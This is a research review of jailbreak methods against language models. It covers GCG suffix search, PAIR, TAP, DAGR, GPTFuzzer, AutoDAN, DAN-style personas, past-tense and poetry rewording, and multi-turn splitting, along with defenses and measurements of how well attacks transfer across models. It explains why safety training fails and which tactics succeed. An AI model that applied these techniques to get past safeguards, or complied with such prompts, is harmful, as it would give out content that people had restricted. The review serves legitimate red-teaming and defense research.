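GCG needs a lot of compute. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* reports that the standard attack on two models takes 513,000 model evaluations, or 513 per model at each step (presumably the 512 candidates and one pass for the gradient). That is five to six orders of magnitude more than an image attack, and a single suffix can take hours on several GPUs. Best-of-N is far cheaper for small budgets, since the 100 tries that reached a 50% success rate on GPT-4o cost $9.

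Mądry and colleagues could train a defense by attacking every training image, because each attack took only a few gradient steps. Doing the same for language models with GCG would make training extremely slow. R2D2 does train a model against GCG, but the protection may not extend to prompts built differently.

### What stops it

GCG's suffixes are gibberish, which makes them easy to spot. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* tested a filter that rejects any prompt with a higher perplexity than every request in AdvBench. On each of five models, at most 1% of GCG's prompts passed. The filter also rejected 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% when it checked the prompt in windows of ten tokens.

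The researchers then added perplexity to GCG's loss so that it would look for suffixes that were both effective and plausible. GCG did badly at this, with about one in five of the new prompts passing the windowed filter, and giving perplexity more weight made the attack useless. Shorter suffixes helped a little. Ten-token suffixes succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 32% for twenty-token ones, and passed the filter more often.

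A year later, Boreiko and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. GCG lost little of its effectiveness after they adapted it to their perplexity limit. Their limit was much more lenient, which probably explains most of the difference.

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which studies hidden instructions rather than jailbreaks, a perplexity filter worked extremely well against a search that produced gibberish but poorly against one that produced readable text.

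Another defense exploits how fragile the suffixes are. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that randomly changing 10% of a GCG suffix's characters could reduce its success rate to below 1%. Their defense makes N copies of the incoming prompt, changes some characters in each, runs the model on all of them, and returns a reply that agrees with the majority. If α is the probability that the changes break the attack in one copy, the defense succeeds with probability

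Σ C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the defense holds 99.4% of the time. If the attack usually survives the changes, so that α = 0.1, the defense holds 0.2% of the time. The vote magnifies whatever a single copy does. It also multiplies the cost of running the model by N, and *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) objects that random character changes can garble ordinary requests so badly that the model no longer understands them.

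Best-of-N also uses random character changes, but as an attack. A change that breaks a carefully tuned suffix may occasionally get a plain request past the model's training. The two results don't conflict, because the attacker needs only one success in thousands of tries, while the defender uses the majority result, which a reply that appears one time in a hundred almost never changes.

Paraphrasing the prompt before the model reads it also removes the suffix. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, paraphrasing cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the rate with no attack. It lowered the quality of ordinary answers by 10 to 15%, and an attacker with the paraphrasing model's weights could find input that made that model reproduce the suffix word for word.

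Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected the published figures for defenses like these in August 2026. They then tested the defenses on six open models with 100 prompts, mostly from public sources, that use personas, fiction and similar tactics. Without a defense, the average success rate was 13.3%.

| Defense | How it works | Published result on token-level attacks | ASR on the 100 prompts |
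|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Rejects improbable text | Nearly 90% of GCG strings score above 1,000 | 11.5% |
| SmoothLLM | Changes characters in copies and takes a vote | GCG falls below 1% after 10% character changes | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | Deletes tokens from the end and checks what remains | Detects 92% or 99%, depending on the safety filter | 13.2% |

Erase-and-Check provably catches harmful requests with an added suffix at least as often as its safety filter catches the bare requests, as long as the suffix is no longer than the defense's limit. This is because one of the shortened prompts it checks is then the bare request. The proof doesn't apply to a request rewritten as a story, because deleting the end of the story doesn't recover the bare request.

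None of the three defenses made much difference to the human-written prompts, even though the prompts weren't adapted to them. Pratap and colleagues report that SmoothLLM raised Phi-4's attack success rate from 24% to 38%, but that increase may be noise. The perplexity filter flagged no prompts in 3,000 records, so it can't have changed any replies, yet Phi-4's rate with the filter was 11%. If the rate can differ by 13 points between two runs that should be equivalent, a 14-point rise is weak evidence that SmoothLLM made the model worse. The averages also come almost entirely from two models, because the other four refused all 100 prompts with no defense.

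### Neighborhood, length and target phrase

Token search fails partly because its neighborhood is small, and comparing AutoPrompt with GCG tests this fairly directly. Both shortlist 256 tokens per position and evaluate 512 candidates per step. AutoPrompt chooses one position before each step and tries replacements only there, while GCG draws from all twenty positions, so its shortlist is twenty times as large. Zou and colleagues tested how often each method could make two models output exact harmful strings. AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% of the strings with Vicuna and 3% with Llama 2, and GCG on 88% and 57%. Some of GCG's gain may come from evaluating fewer duplicates, since AutoPrompt has only 256 different candidates to fill its 512 evaluations.

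Any twenty-token suffix is at most twenty swaps from any other, and GCG makes 500, so distance doesn't keep it from reaching a good suffix. It also keeps searching when no candidate is an improvement, because it moves to the best of its 512 candidates even if that one is worse than the current suffix. If GCG misses a good suffix, it is probably because the loss didn't guide the search toward it.

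Zou and colleagues' results suggest that this happens often. GCG found separate suffixes for 56% of requests on Llama 2 7B. They also used GCG to search for one suffix that would work on 25 requests at once, by adding up the losses. That suffix worked on 88% of the 25 and on 84% of 100 other requests. So twenty-token suffixes that work on most requests exist, and many of the separate searches failed to find them, just as ARCA and GBDA had failed to find the sequences that Carlini and colleagues knew to exist. The joint search used more computation, because it tested each candidate on up to 25 requests. A better optimizer might close this gap without changing the neighborhood, and researchers have since built several, some with the help of AI agents.

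The target phrase is another kind of limit. A suffix that would lead the model to comply in other words scores poorly, and a suffix can score well without getting what the attacker wanted. In one of Carlini and colleagues' tests, Vicuna produced the abusive words and then added that it was only joking. It is less certain how much the exact wording matters. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried other words of agreement in place of "Sure" and saw no improvement. On R2D2 they changed the target to "Step", but only to match the new template.

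The evidence on length is mixed. Carlini and colleagues' programs did better with more tokens. But *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* points out that every added token multiplies the number of possible suffixes by the size of the vocabulary, so a longer suffix may be harder to find with the same budget. Andriushchenko and colleagues found 25 tokens nearly optimal on Gemma 7B. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) questions the convention of putting the tokens at the end of the prompt and varies their position.

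A suffix of 20 or 25 tokens limits how far the search can change tactics, though, because it can't rewrite the text around the suffix. GPT-4o is the best example. The general template scored 0% there, and adding random search barely helped. Andriushchenko and colleagues then rewrote the template by hand, and it reached 72% before any search over the suffix. They were guided by the probabilities of the model's first token, much the same score the random search used, but they could change any part of the prompt.

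## 2022 to 2024: language models that rewrite the prompt

ChatGPT users rewrote whole prompts by hand before programs could do it for them. In late 2022, a Reddit user posted a persona called DAN, for "Do Anything Now", that supposedly had no rules to follow. Other users wrote variants, and by April 2023 a website called Jailbreak Chat was collecting and ranking such prompts.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, tested four of the site's top-ranked prompts among 30 methods. They used 32 requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, read the replies themselves, and counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality. One persona prompt worked on 75% of the requests with GPT-4 and 97% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Claude v1.3 refused this and every other role-play attack, and even a harmless request inside the same role-play, apparently because Anthropic had trained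 it against this tactic.

But Claude answered each of the 32 requests with at least one of the other methods. Someone who kept refining the persona would probably have concluded that Claude was secure, even though switching tactics would have worked. The best method combined several tactics and succeeded on 94% of requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude. At least one of the three best methods worked on 96% of 317 new requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

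### Two ways that safety training fails

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for these results. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can set these goals against each other. For instance, the user can tell the model to open its reply with a particular cheerful phrase. The model has learned to follow harmless instructions like this, and once the phrase is there, a refusal would be an unlikely continuation. With GPT-4, this worked on 7 of the 32 requests, compared with 2 when the phrase was a neutral greeting. Rules that banned the usual vocabulary of refusals worked on 8 requests, and the reversed rules worked on none.

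The second explanation is mismatched generalization. A model learns to read from a much wider range of text than its safety training covers, so it may understand a request in a form that it never learned to refuse. When Wei and colleagues wrote requests in a common computer encoding and asked for encoded replies, GPT-4 complied with 34% of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model, complied with 3%, mostly because it couldn't read the encoding.

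Both explanations suggest why a new frame can work where a small edit doesn't. Changing "explain" to "describe" adds no instruction that conflicts with refusing, and the wording stays close to the examples in the model's safety training. A persona or a story adds instructions the model has learned to follow and makes the request look less like the ones it has learned to refuse.

These two explanations don't show that reframing is always better, because they also cover token-level attacks. A gibberish suffix is unusual text too, and GCG chooses it to make an agreeable opening likely. The evidence for both explanations is also indirect, because Wei and colleagues had no access to the training of the closed models they tested. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the explanations a hypothesis and the causes of jailbreaks "insufficiently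 understood".

Combining tactics may matter more than picking the right one. On Claude v1.3, the fixed opening phrase succeeded on 0% of requests, the ban on refusal words on 16%, and the encoding on 38%. Together they succeeded on 66%. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on this idea by hypothesizing that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination, because safety training hasn't covered the combination.

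### Programs that vary human templates

The first programs to work on whole prompts used tactics that people had developed. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapted fuzzing, a way of finding software bugs by feeding a program many altered inputs. It started with jailbreak templates collected from the internet, each with a slot for any request. The program picks a template, alters it, inserts a request, sends the result to the target and uses a judge to check whether it worked. It adds successful new templates to the collection and discards the rest.

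One test shows why Yu and colleagues expected this to work. A template that had succeeded on an older version of GPT-3.5 Turbo failed on a newer one, but it worked on both after they added some text at the beginning. OpenAI's update had made the model better at refusing the original template, but not a close variant.

The program also has to decide which template to alter next. If it always took the most successful one, it would never find out whether the others were any good. One of the rules that Yu and colleagues considered gives each template the score

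score = r + c × √(2 × ln N / (n + 1))

where r is the template's average success so far, n is how often the program has picked it, N is the number of rounds so far, and c is a constant that sets how much to favor neglected templates. Suppose c = 1 and the program has run 100 rounds. A template with an average of 0.5 after 40 picks scores 0.97. One with an average of only 0.1 after 9 picks scores 1.06, so the program tries that one next. Even with this rule, the program can keep returning to the descendants of one early success, so Yu and colleagues replaced it with a tree search meant to keep the collection more varied.

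GPTFuzzer reports success rates above 90% on ChatGPT and Llama 2, even when all the starting templates had failed. Its program is supposed to alter the templates while keeping the same or a similar meaning, so the results are good evidence that rewording can make a failed tactic work. A program's success therefore doesn't always mean it has found a new tactic.

*AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) stays even closer to its starting point, a single human-written template. A language model writes variants of the template, and a genetic algorithm improves this population by selecting and recombining the best prompts. The algorithm scores each prompt with GCG's loss, so the attack needs the target's token probabilities as well as its replies. The best prompts pass to the next round unchanged. The others swap sentences with each other, and a language model rewords some of them. The algorithm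 also gives every word the average score of the prompts that contain it, then replaces words in other prompts with higher-scoring near-synonyms.

Liu and colleagues thought it essential to stay close to the original template because it had already proved effective. The resulting prompts are readable, unlike GCG's suffixes. But swapping sentences and synonyms can hardly turn a persona into a different tactic, so the result depends heavily on the starting template. It also depends on the requests. In *Diversity Helps Jailbreak Large Language Models*, Zhao, Ben-Levi and colleagues (2024) measured AutoDAN's success rate on Llama 2 7B as 96% with AdvBench and 9% with HarmBench.

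### PAIR: an attacker model that reads the replies

The next step was to do without the template. In Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, an attacker model writes the prompt itself. It works as follows:

1. The attacker model receives the harmful request and a set of starting instructions, and writes a prompt.
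2. The target replies. It sees only this prompt, with no memory of earlier attempts.
3. A judge reads the prompt and the reply and decides whether the attack worked.
4. If it failed, the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the score. It writes a short note on what to improve, then a new prompt.

A sequence of such attempts is called a stream. Chao and colleagues ran 30 separate streams of up to three attempts each, for a maximum of 90 queries per request.

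PAIR attacked several models with 100 requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, using the open model Mixtral as the attacker. It succeeded on 88% of requests against Vicuna, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 and 48% against GPT-4. A success took 10 queries on average against Vicuna and about 24 against GPT-4. GCG succeeded on 56% of requests against Vicuna, using about 256,000 queries. On Vicuna, PAIR cost about three cents per request and took half a minute, while GCG took nearly two hours. PAIR did badly against models with stronger safety training, succeeding on 4% of requests against Llama 2 and on 3% and 0% against two Claude models. GCG also did badly against Llama 2, succeeding on 2%.

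The judge in these tests was Llama Guard, a model trained to recognize unsafe content. On 100 replies that people had labeled, it counted 7% of the failed jailbreaks as successes and missed 47% of the successful ones. Chao and colleagues preferred undercounting jailbreaks to counting harmless replies as jailbreaks, so PAIR's true success rates may be higher.

Chao and colleagues also compared PAIR with ten popular templates from Jailbreak Chat, whose success rates averaged 56% on Vicuna, 20% on GPT-3.5 and 3% on GPT-4. They caution that the comparison favors the templates, because they picked the ten best. But it also favors PAIR, which had up to 90 tries per request, while the template figure is an average over templates rather than the share of requests that at least one of them broke. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether PAIR was better than people at the time, especially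 people who could read the replies and adapt.

PAIR's feedback loop matters less than one might expect. Most successes came on the first or second attempt in a stream, and the first attempt uses no feedback. When Chao and colleagues let the streams run past 50 attempts, the attacker model got stuck repeating itself, so they chose many short streams. Much of PAIR's success seems to come from sampling many opening guesses, which depend on the attacker model and its starting instructions.

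### TAP: branching and pruning

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) kept PAIR's three models and changed the search. In Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the attacker model writes four revisions of each prompt instead of one. A relevance check then deletes every revision that no longer asks for the information in the original request. The target answers the rest, the judge scores each answer from 1 to 10, and only the ten highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes this as a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best candidates at each step.

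The first round produces four prompts, the second up to 16, and each later round up to 40. Over ten rounds, the search makes at most 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 queries, and usually far fewer because it deletes irrelevant prompts and stops at the first success. PAIR is the special case with one revision per prompt and no deletions.

Mehrotra and colleagues ran both methods on 50 requests from AdvBench, with Vicuna as the attacker model and GPT-4 as the judge. The query counts are averages that include failed requests.

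| Target model | PAIR: ASR | PAIR: queries | TAP: ASR | TAP: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 94% | 14.7 | 98% | 11.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 37.7 | 76% | 23.1 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |

TAP did better on every target and used fewer queries on all but Llama 2 and Claude 3 Opus. The size of its lead is less certain, because Mehrotra and colleagues found that GPT-4, as judge, wrongly counted 13% of failures as successes. When they judged the replies themselves, TAP's lead on GPT-4 Turbo shrank from 40 points to 18. Llama 2 again resisted both methods, while GCG's published success rate on it was 54%, so readable prompts from an attacker model did not replace token-level search on that model.

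Most of the gain came from branching. With only one revision per prompt, TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%, even though Mehrotra and colleagues repeated the smaller search up to 40 times to compensate. Without the relevance check, the rate fell to 72% and the number of queries more than doubled. Off-topic prompts took up places among the ten kept, and the prompt after an off-topic one was also off-topic up to half the time.

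### New tactics or new wording

Neither experiment shows whether these loops change tactics. TAP's gain from branching could come from trying a wider range of frames or more versions of the same one. The best evidence is in PAIR's starting instructions, which *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) describes as highly sophisticated and complex. Chao and colleagues wrote three versions, one each for role-play, logical argument and appeals to authority. The instructions also include example prompts and explanations of why such prompts might work. Chao and colleagues therefore chose the tactics before the search began, and each stream started with one of them.

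When Chao and colleagues ran the three versions separately on Vicuna, role-play accounted for 82 of the 88 successes, so an attacker that used only role-play would have had nearly the same success rate. This is a weakness of the measure as much as of the attack, because the success rate counts only whether some prompt worked, not how many tactics succeeded. An attacker that relied on role-play would do poorly on a model like Claude v1.3, which refused every role-play. PAIR's low success rates on the later Claude models fit this, though Chao and colleagues attribute them to safety training in general.

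Removing the examples from the instructions lowered PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 93% to 76% and made its prompts more direct and less creative. Removing the improvement notes lowered the rate only to 87%. What appears to be the same default setup scored 88% in another of the paper's tests, so the notes may have made no difference.

Mehrotra and colleagues noticed that many of PAIR's first prompts followed "nearly identical strategies", and suspected the cause was that every stream started from the same conversation history. Perez and colleagues had found similar repetition in 2022, when they used one language model to write test questions for another. PAIR's three approaches follow a 2024 study, so Mehrotra and colleagues were probably describing an earlier version with a single set of instructions. Still, running additional streams evidently doesn't guarantee a wider range of tactics.

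Examples of TAP runs suggest the same thing. In one run against PaLM 2, a Google model, the attacker model noted that it was time to adjust tactics, then wrote four prompts in a row that asked the target to imagine something: governments with secret programs, a future society, a group of activists, and an app that someone had tampered with. Only the setting changed. In a run against GPT-3.5, the attacker did move from a journalist persona to a plain request for a made-up story. Two runs can't show how common either pattern is, but they show that a model's note about changing its approach is poor evidence that the approach changed.

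The judge's scores don't help the attacker much either. Zhao and colleagues plotted TAP's scores on two tasks and found them mostly flat, with prompts scoring 1 until one suddenly scored 10. GCG's loss would show which of two refused prompts came closer to working, but scores based only on the refusals usually don't. TAP breaks ties arbitrarily, so as long as every prompt scores 1, it keeps an arbitrary ten.

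### DAGR: instructions to be different

Zhao and colleagues concluded that an attacker model should write new prompts instead of trying to improve failed ones. Their method, Diversified Attack Grouping Refinement (DAGR), alternates between a strategy-level step and a local one. In each round, the attacker model must first write a prompt as different as possible from the last five it tried. If that fails, it writes up to five close variants that disguise sensitive words. The process ends after five rounds or at the first success. However, the attacker model's instructions themselves recommend role-play and disguising sensitive words.

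To find the right balance, they fixed the total at 24 prompts per request and varied how many were fresh starts.

| Fresh prompts | Close variants | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 55% |
| 5 | 19 | 75% |
| 8 | 16 | 60% |
| 24 | 0 | 55% |

This is close to a controlled comparison that would separate an attack's reach from how well it searches, because the number of prompts stays the same and only the size of the steps changes. The result suggests that both matter, since an attacker that only refines its first idea does as badly as one that keeps trying new ideas without refining them. But every rate in the table is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that the test used as few as 20 requests. In that case, the best and worst rows would differ by four requests.

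On 200 HarmBench requests with GPT-4o mini, DAGR succeeded on 87%, PAIR on 30% and TAP on 17%. But Zhao and colleagues stopped every method after 15 minutes per request, which hurt the slower ones, and used GPT-3.5 as both attacker model and judge. In a smaller test with GPT-4 as the judge, PAIR's rate on GPT-3.5 rose from 22% to 76%, while DAGR's rose only from 78% to 84%. PAIR and TAP use the judge's scores to choose their next step, so a poor judge worsens their search as well as miscounting their results. DAGR still led on GPT-4, by 76% to 54%, and on Llama 2, by 66% to 14%. Their judge counted any reply that addressed the prompt without refusing as a success. It agreed with human inspection only 85% of the time, and it probably favors stories that avoid a refusal without revealing much.

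Zhao and colleagues also mapped the prompts generated by DAGR, PAIR and TAP. They converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and used t-SNE to plot the embeddings in two dimensions. DAGR's points are spread more widely than PAIR's and TAP's.

The maps are suggestive, but they don't measure variety in tactics. t-SNE shows which points are close neighbors, but the distances between groups in its pictures are unreliable, and Zhao and colleagues give no number for the spread in these maps. The underlying numbers also reflect a prompt's subject, whatever tactic it uses. Three of DAGR's successful prompts against GPT-4o, which the paper prints in full, cast the model as a detective, an operative on an urgent mission and a conservationist. They answer different requests, so they wouldn't appear on the same map, but they show how prompts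 with little subject matter in common can share a tactic, since each gives the model a persona and an invented assignment. Telling whether an attacker has changed tactics requires labeling the tactics.

Zhao and colleagues gave the attacker model three versions of the instructions, each asking for a different amount of variety between prompts. The prompts differed more when the instructions asked for more variety, as measured directly on the lists of numbers, and the success rate rose with the difference.

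### Why task splitting doesn't fit

No amount of variety would let these programs split a task across several questions, because they look for one prompt. Chao and colleagues state the problem as

find P such that Judge(P, R) = 1

where R is the target's reply to P. Splitting a task needs a series of prompts P₁ to Pₙ, with replies R₁ to Rₙ, such that

Judge(P₁ … Pₙ, combined R₁ … Rₙ) = 1, although Judge(Pᵢ, Rᵢ) = 0 for every single i

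Someone splitting up a request for a rye bread recipe might ask about flour in one message, rising times in another and oven temperatures in a third. PAIR's judge would check each answer against the whole recipe and report three failures. The attacker model would then try to rewrite the flour question until it produced a full recipe, undoing the split. TAP would probably never send the questions, because its relevance check deletes prompts that don't ask for the same information as the original request. The target also sees each prompt with no history, so a later question can't build on an earlier answer.

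GPTFuzzer is also limited to single-message attacks, by choice. Yu and colleagues found human-written templates that ran over several messages and converted them into single prompts so that each try would take one query.

A related trick fits in a single prompt. An attacker can break suspicious words into fragments and ask the model to put them back together. When Wei and colleagues had GPT-4 choose the words to break up, this succeeded on 34% of requests with GPT-4 and 59% with Claude v1.3. But the target still receives the whole request at once and can recognize it after reassembling the words, whereas no single message in a split task contains enough to recognize.

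Both of Wei and colleagues' explanations suggest that spreading a request over several turns should work. According to *Speak Out of Turn* (2024), safety training contains few multi-turn conversations, so such a request falls outside what the model has learned to refuse. Models have also learned to follow a user's instructions from one turn to the next, which makes them more likely to keep cooperating. Wei and colleagues left multi-turn attacks as an open question, and Chao and colleagues listed them as future work for PAIR. Other researchers soon built attackers that hold a conversation. Giving PAIR a much stronger attacker model would not have been enough, because PAIR would still have judged each question as a complete attack.

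## 2023 to 2026: which attacks still work on other models and later versions

An attacker who can't run GCG on a closed model can still try a suffix found on an open model, which may transfer. Researchers use "transfer" for three different tests.

| Transfer across | What stays the same | What changes | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | The target model and the added text | The harmful request | Find a suffix on some requests and try it on others |
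| Models | The attack | The target model | Find the attack on one model and try it on models the search never used |
| Versions | The attack and the product's name | The release | Run the attack on an older and a newer release |

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) call transfer across requests "intra-model" and transfer across models "inter-model" in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. Transfer across versions is the hardest to test cleanly because companies update closed models without announcing it.

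The attack success rate can overstate how well an attack transfers, since some targets comply with harmful requests even without an attack. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) therefore report the gain, which is the success rate with the suffix minus the rate without it. If a target answers 8 of 100 harmful requests without the suffix and 20 with it, the gain is 12 points. They count a negative gain as zero, so a suffix that makes refusals more likely doesn't lower the average.

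Attacks also differ in what the attacker carries over to a new model. A GCG suffix is a fixed string, so an attacker who has only that string has one kind of prompt to try. With a tactic, the attacker can write a new prompt for each request and reword it many times. An attack program like TAP can rerun its whole search using the new target's replies. Working on ten models is therefore an easier test for a tactic than for a suffix.

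### GCG's transfer rates in 2023

Zou and colleagues tested transfer across both requests and models. As in their search for one suffix that works on 25 requests, they added up the losses over requests, but also over several open models. They optimized two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna and a third on Vicuna and Guanaco, another open model. They then sent closed models 388 other requests with these suffixes attached.

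| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Suffix from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The paper's most striking figures are in the last row, but there the attacker gets four tries, one with each of the three suffixes and one with all three joined together. The Vicuna row shows the result for the better of two suffixes. For PaLM 2, Zou and colleagues sampled eight replies to each prompt and counted a success if any of them was harmful. On GPT-4, a single suffix worked about a third of the time, while just asking the model to open its reply with an agreeable phrase worked 13.1% of the time.

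These rates are still high for suffixes that a program had found on much weaker models. The suffixes succeeded nearly every time on several open models that the search hadn't used. Claude 2 was the only closed model with a low rate, and Zou and colleagues suspected that a content filter in its chat interface was partly responsible.

### Later tests of the same suffixes

Meade and colleagues repeated the procedure with 13 open models as targets. They used the same combinations of source models, ran GCG three times for each combination, and averaged the results of the three suffixes instead of reporting only the best. They tested the suffixes only on the 25 requests that GCG had used, so they measured transfer to other models but not to other requests.

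The suffixes' average gain was zero on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling 7B, but some suffixes transferred to MPT-7B and Guanaco 7B. Meade and colleagues connect the difference to how developers had trained the models. Llama 2, Gemma and Starling had gone through preference optimization, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies. Developers had trained the others only on examples of good replies. OpenChat 3.5 is an exception, because it belongs to the second group but also resisted the suffixes.

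They then ran GCG on the resistant models themselves, one at a time and in pairs. None of the resulting suffixes worked on a Llama 2 model that the search hadn't used. Suffixes didn't transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 in either direction, even though the same company released the two models together.

But many of these suffixes had also failed on the models GCG used to find them. The three it found on Llama 2 13B had an average gain of 4 points on that model, and two of the three it found on both sizes of Llama 2 together drew no harmful reply from either. A suffix that doesn't work on its source model has no effect to transfer, so this part of the result is as much evidence about GCG's search as about the models.

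Meade and colleagues may also have lowered their success rates by stopping each search after 24 hours, cutting each reply off at 64 tokens, and using Llama Guard as the judge. Llama Guard had missed many successful jailbreaks in Chao and colleagues' tests. Such a judge could lower a success rate considerably, but it could hardly reduce a high one to zero. Meade and colleagues also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 and found little transfer to GPT-4.

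Meade, Patel and Reddy claim that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes, not that none exist. Their paper was first titled *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. A later version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, drops that flat claim and describes the transfer as "poor and inconsistent".

Suffixes transferred much better across requests, at least on models without preference optimization. On four such models, suffixes that GCG had found on 25 AdvBench requests worked even better on 25 other AdvBench requests. They also worked on hate speech and controversial topics, which the search had not used. They were clearly weaker on only one of the five sets of requests.

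Ball and colleagues ran GCG 100 times for each of 100 requests on each of four small open models, producing 10,000 suffixes per model. A few suffixes worked on a great many requests, and a few requests could be jailbroken with almost any suffix. Some suffixes failed on the request GCG had optimized them for but worked on others.

This uneven distribution helps explain how the 2023 paper and the retests could both be right. In one test, Ball and colleagues tried 2,000 suffixes on each of 20 requests that Llama 3.2 1B normally refuses, and 552 of the 40,000 combinations (1.4%) worked. An attacker who keeps the best suffix from many runs will see good transfer, even if a researcher who averages over all the runs sees almost none.

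### Past-tense rewording and poetry

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword harmful requests as questions about the past. They sent up to 20 rewordings of each of 100 requests to eight models and repeated the test with the future tense. The table gives the share of requests for which at least one rewording succeeded.

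| Target model | Past tense, GPT-4 as judge | Past tense, Llama 3 70B as judge | Future tense, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% | 51% | 59% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 82% | 41% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 66% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 98% | 56% | 94% |

At most 6% of the plain requests succeeded on any model except R2D2, where 23% did. The 20 tries explain only part of the effect, since a single rewording worked for 57% of requests on GPT-4o. However, the judges disagree a good deal. For example, R2D2 is the weakest model by GPT-4's ratings but about average by Llama 3 70B's.

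The tactic's success also varied by topic. With most models, it almost always worked for requests about hacking and fraud, but it worked less often for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in the second group contain conspicuous words that a model can recognize and refuse in any tense.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested two of OpenAI's models with GCG suffixes that Chao and colleagues had found on Vicuna, one for each request. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the suffixes succeeded on 47% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same rate as rewording the requests in the past tense. With the later GPT-4o, the suffixes succeeded on 1% of requests, compared with 65% for the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion read this as a sign that companies patch the attacks they know about. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o has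 less in common with Vicuna.

The poetry attack is a stricter test of transfer than the past-tense attack because each model gets the same text only once. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 harmful requests written as poems on 25 models from nine companies. The poems succeeded 62% of the time on average, but the rates ranged from 100% on Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0% on GPT-5 nano, so "universal" in the title overstates the result.

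Twenty poems is a small sample, and the results may have depended on the poets' skill. Bisconti and colleagues therefore had DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 requests from a public benchmark into verse, using five of their own poems as style examples. The average success rate rose from 8% for the prose requests to 43% for the verse.

| Company | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
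| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 0.6% of the requests written in verse and 2.3% of those in prose, and GPT-5 answered 6.1% of the verse requests. A tactic that can be described in one word and reads as ordinary language can therefore fail almost completely on some models while it works on others most of the time.

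Three language models judged each reply by majority vote. Their rules were lenient toward the attacks in one respect, because they counted willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe even if the reply gave no usable instructions. All three judges were among the 25 targets, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, also wrote the verse. People checked 600 of the replies and mostly agreed with the judges. The differences between companies are too large for the judges' errors to explain.

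### Why some attacks transfer

Overfitting probably explains much of the trouble suffixes have transferring to other models. GCG searches for any string that lowers the loss on its source model, and such a string may exploit quirks that no other model has. Zou and colleagues saw this in their 500-step search. The suffix's success on closed models rose during the first half of the search and then declined, although the loss on the source models didn't go back up.

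*Snare* (2026), a paper on a defense against suffix search, compares open models with copies fine-tuned with the defense, which adds a small set of trained weights. Suffixes found on either version hardly ever worked on the other. Suffixes can therefore fail to transfer even between models that share nearly all their weights. However, this fine-tuning was meant to interfere with suffix search, so an ordinary update might not have the same effect.

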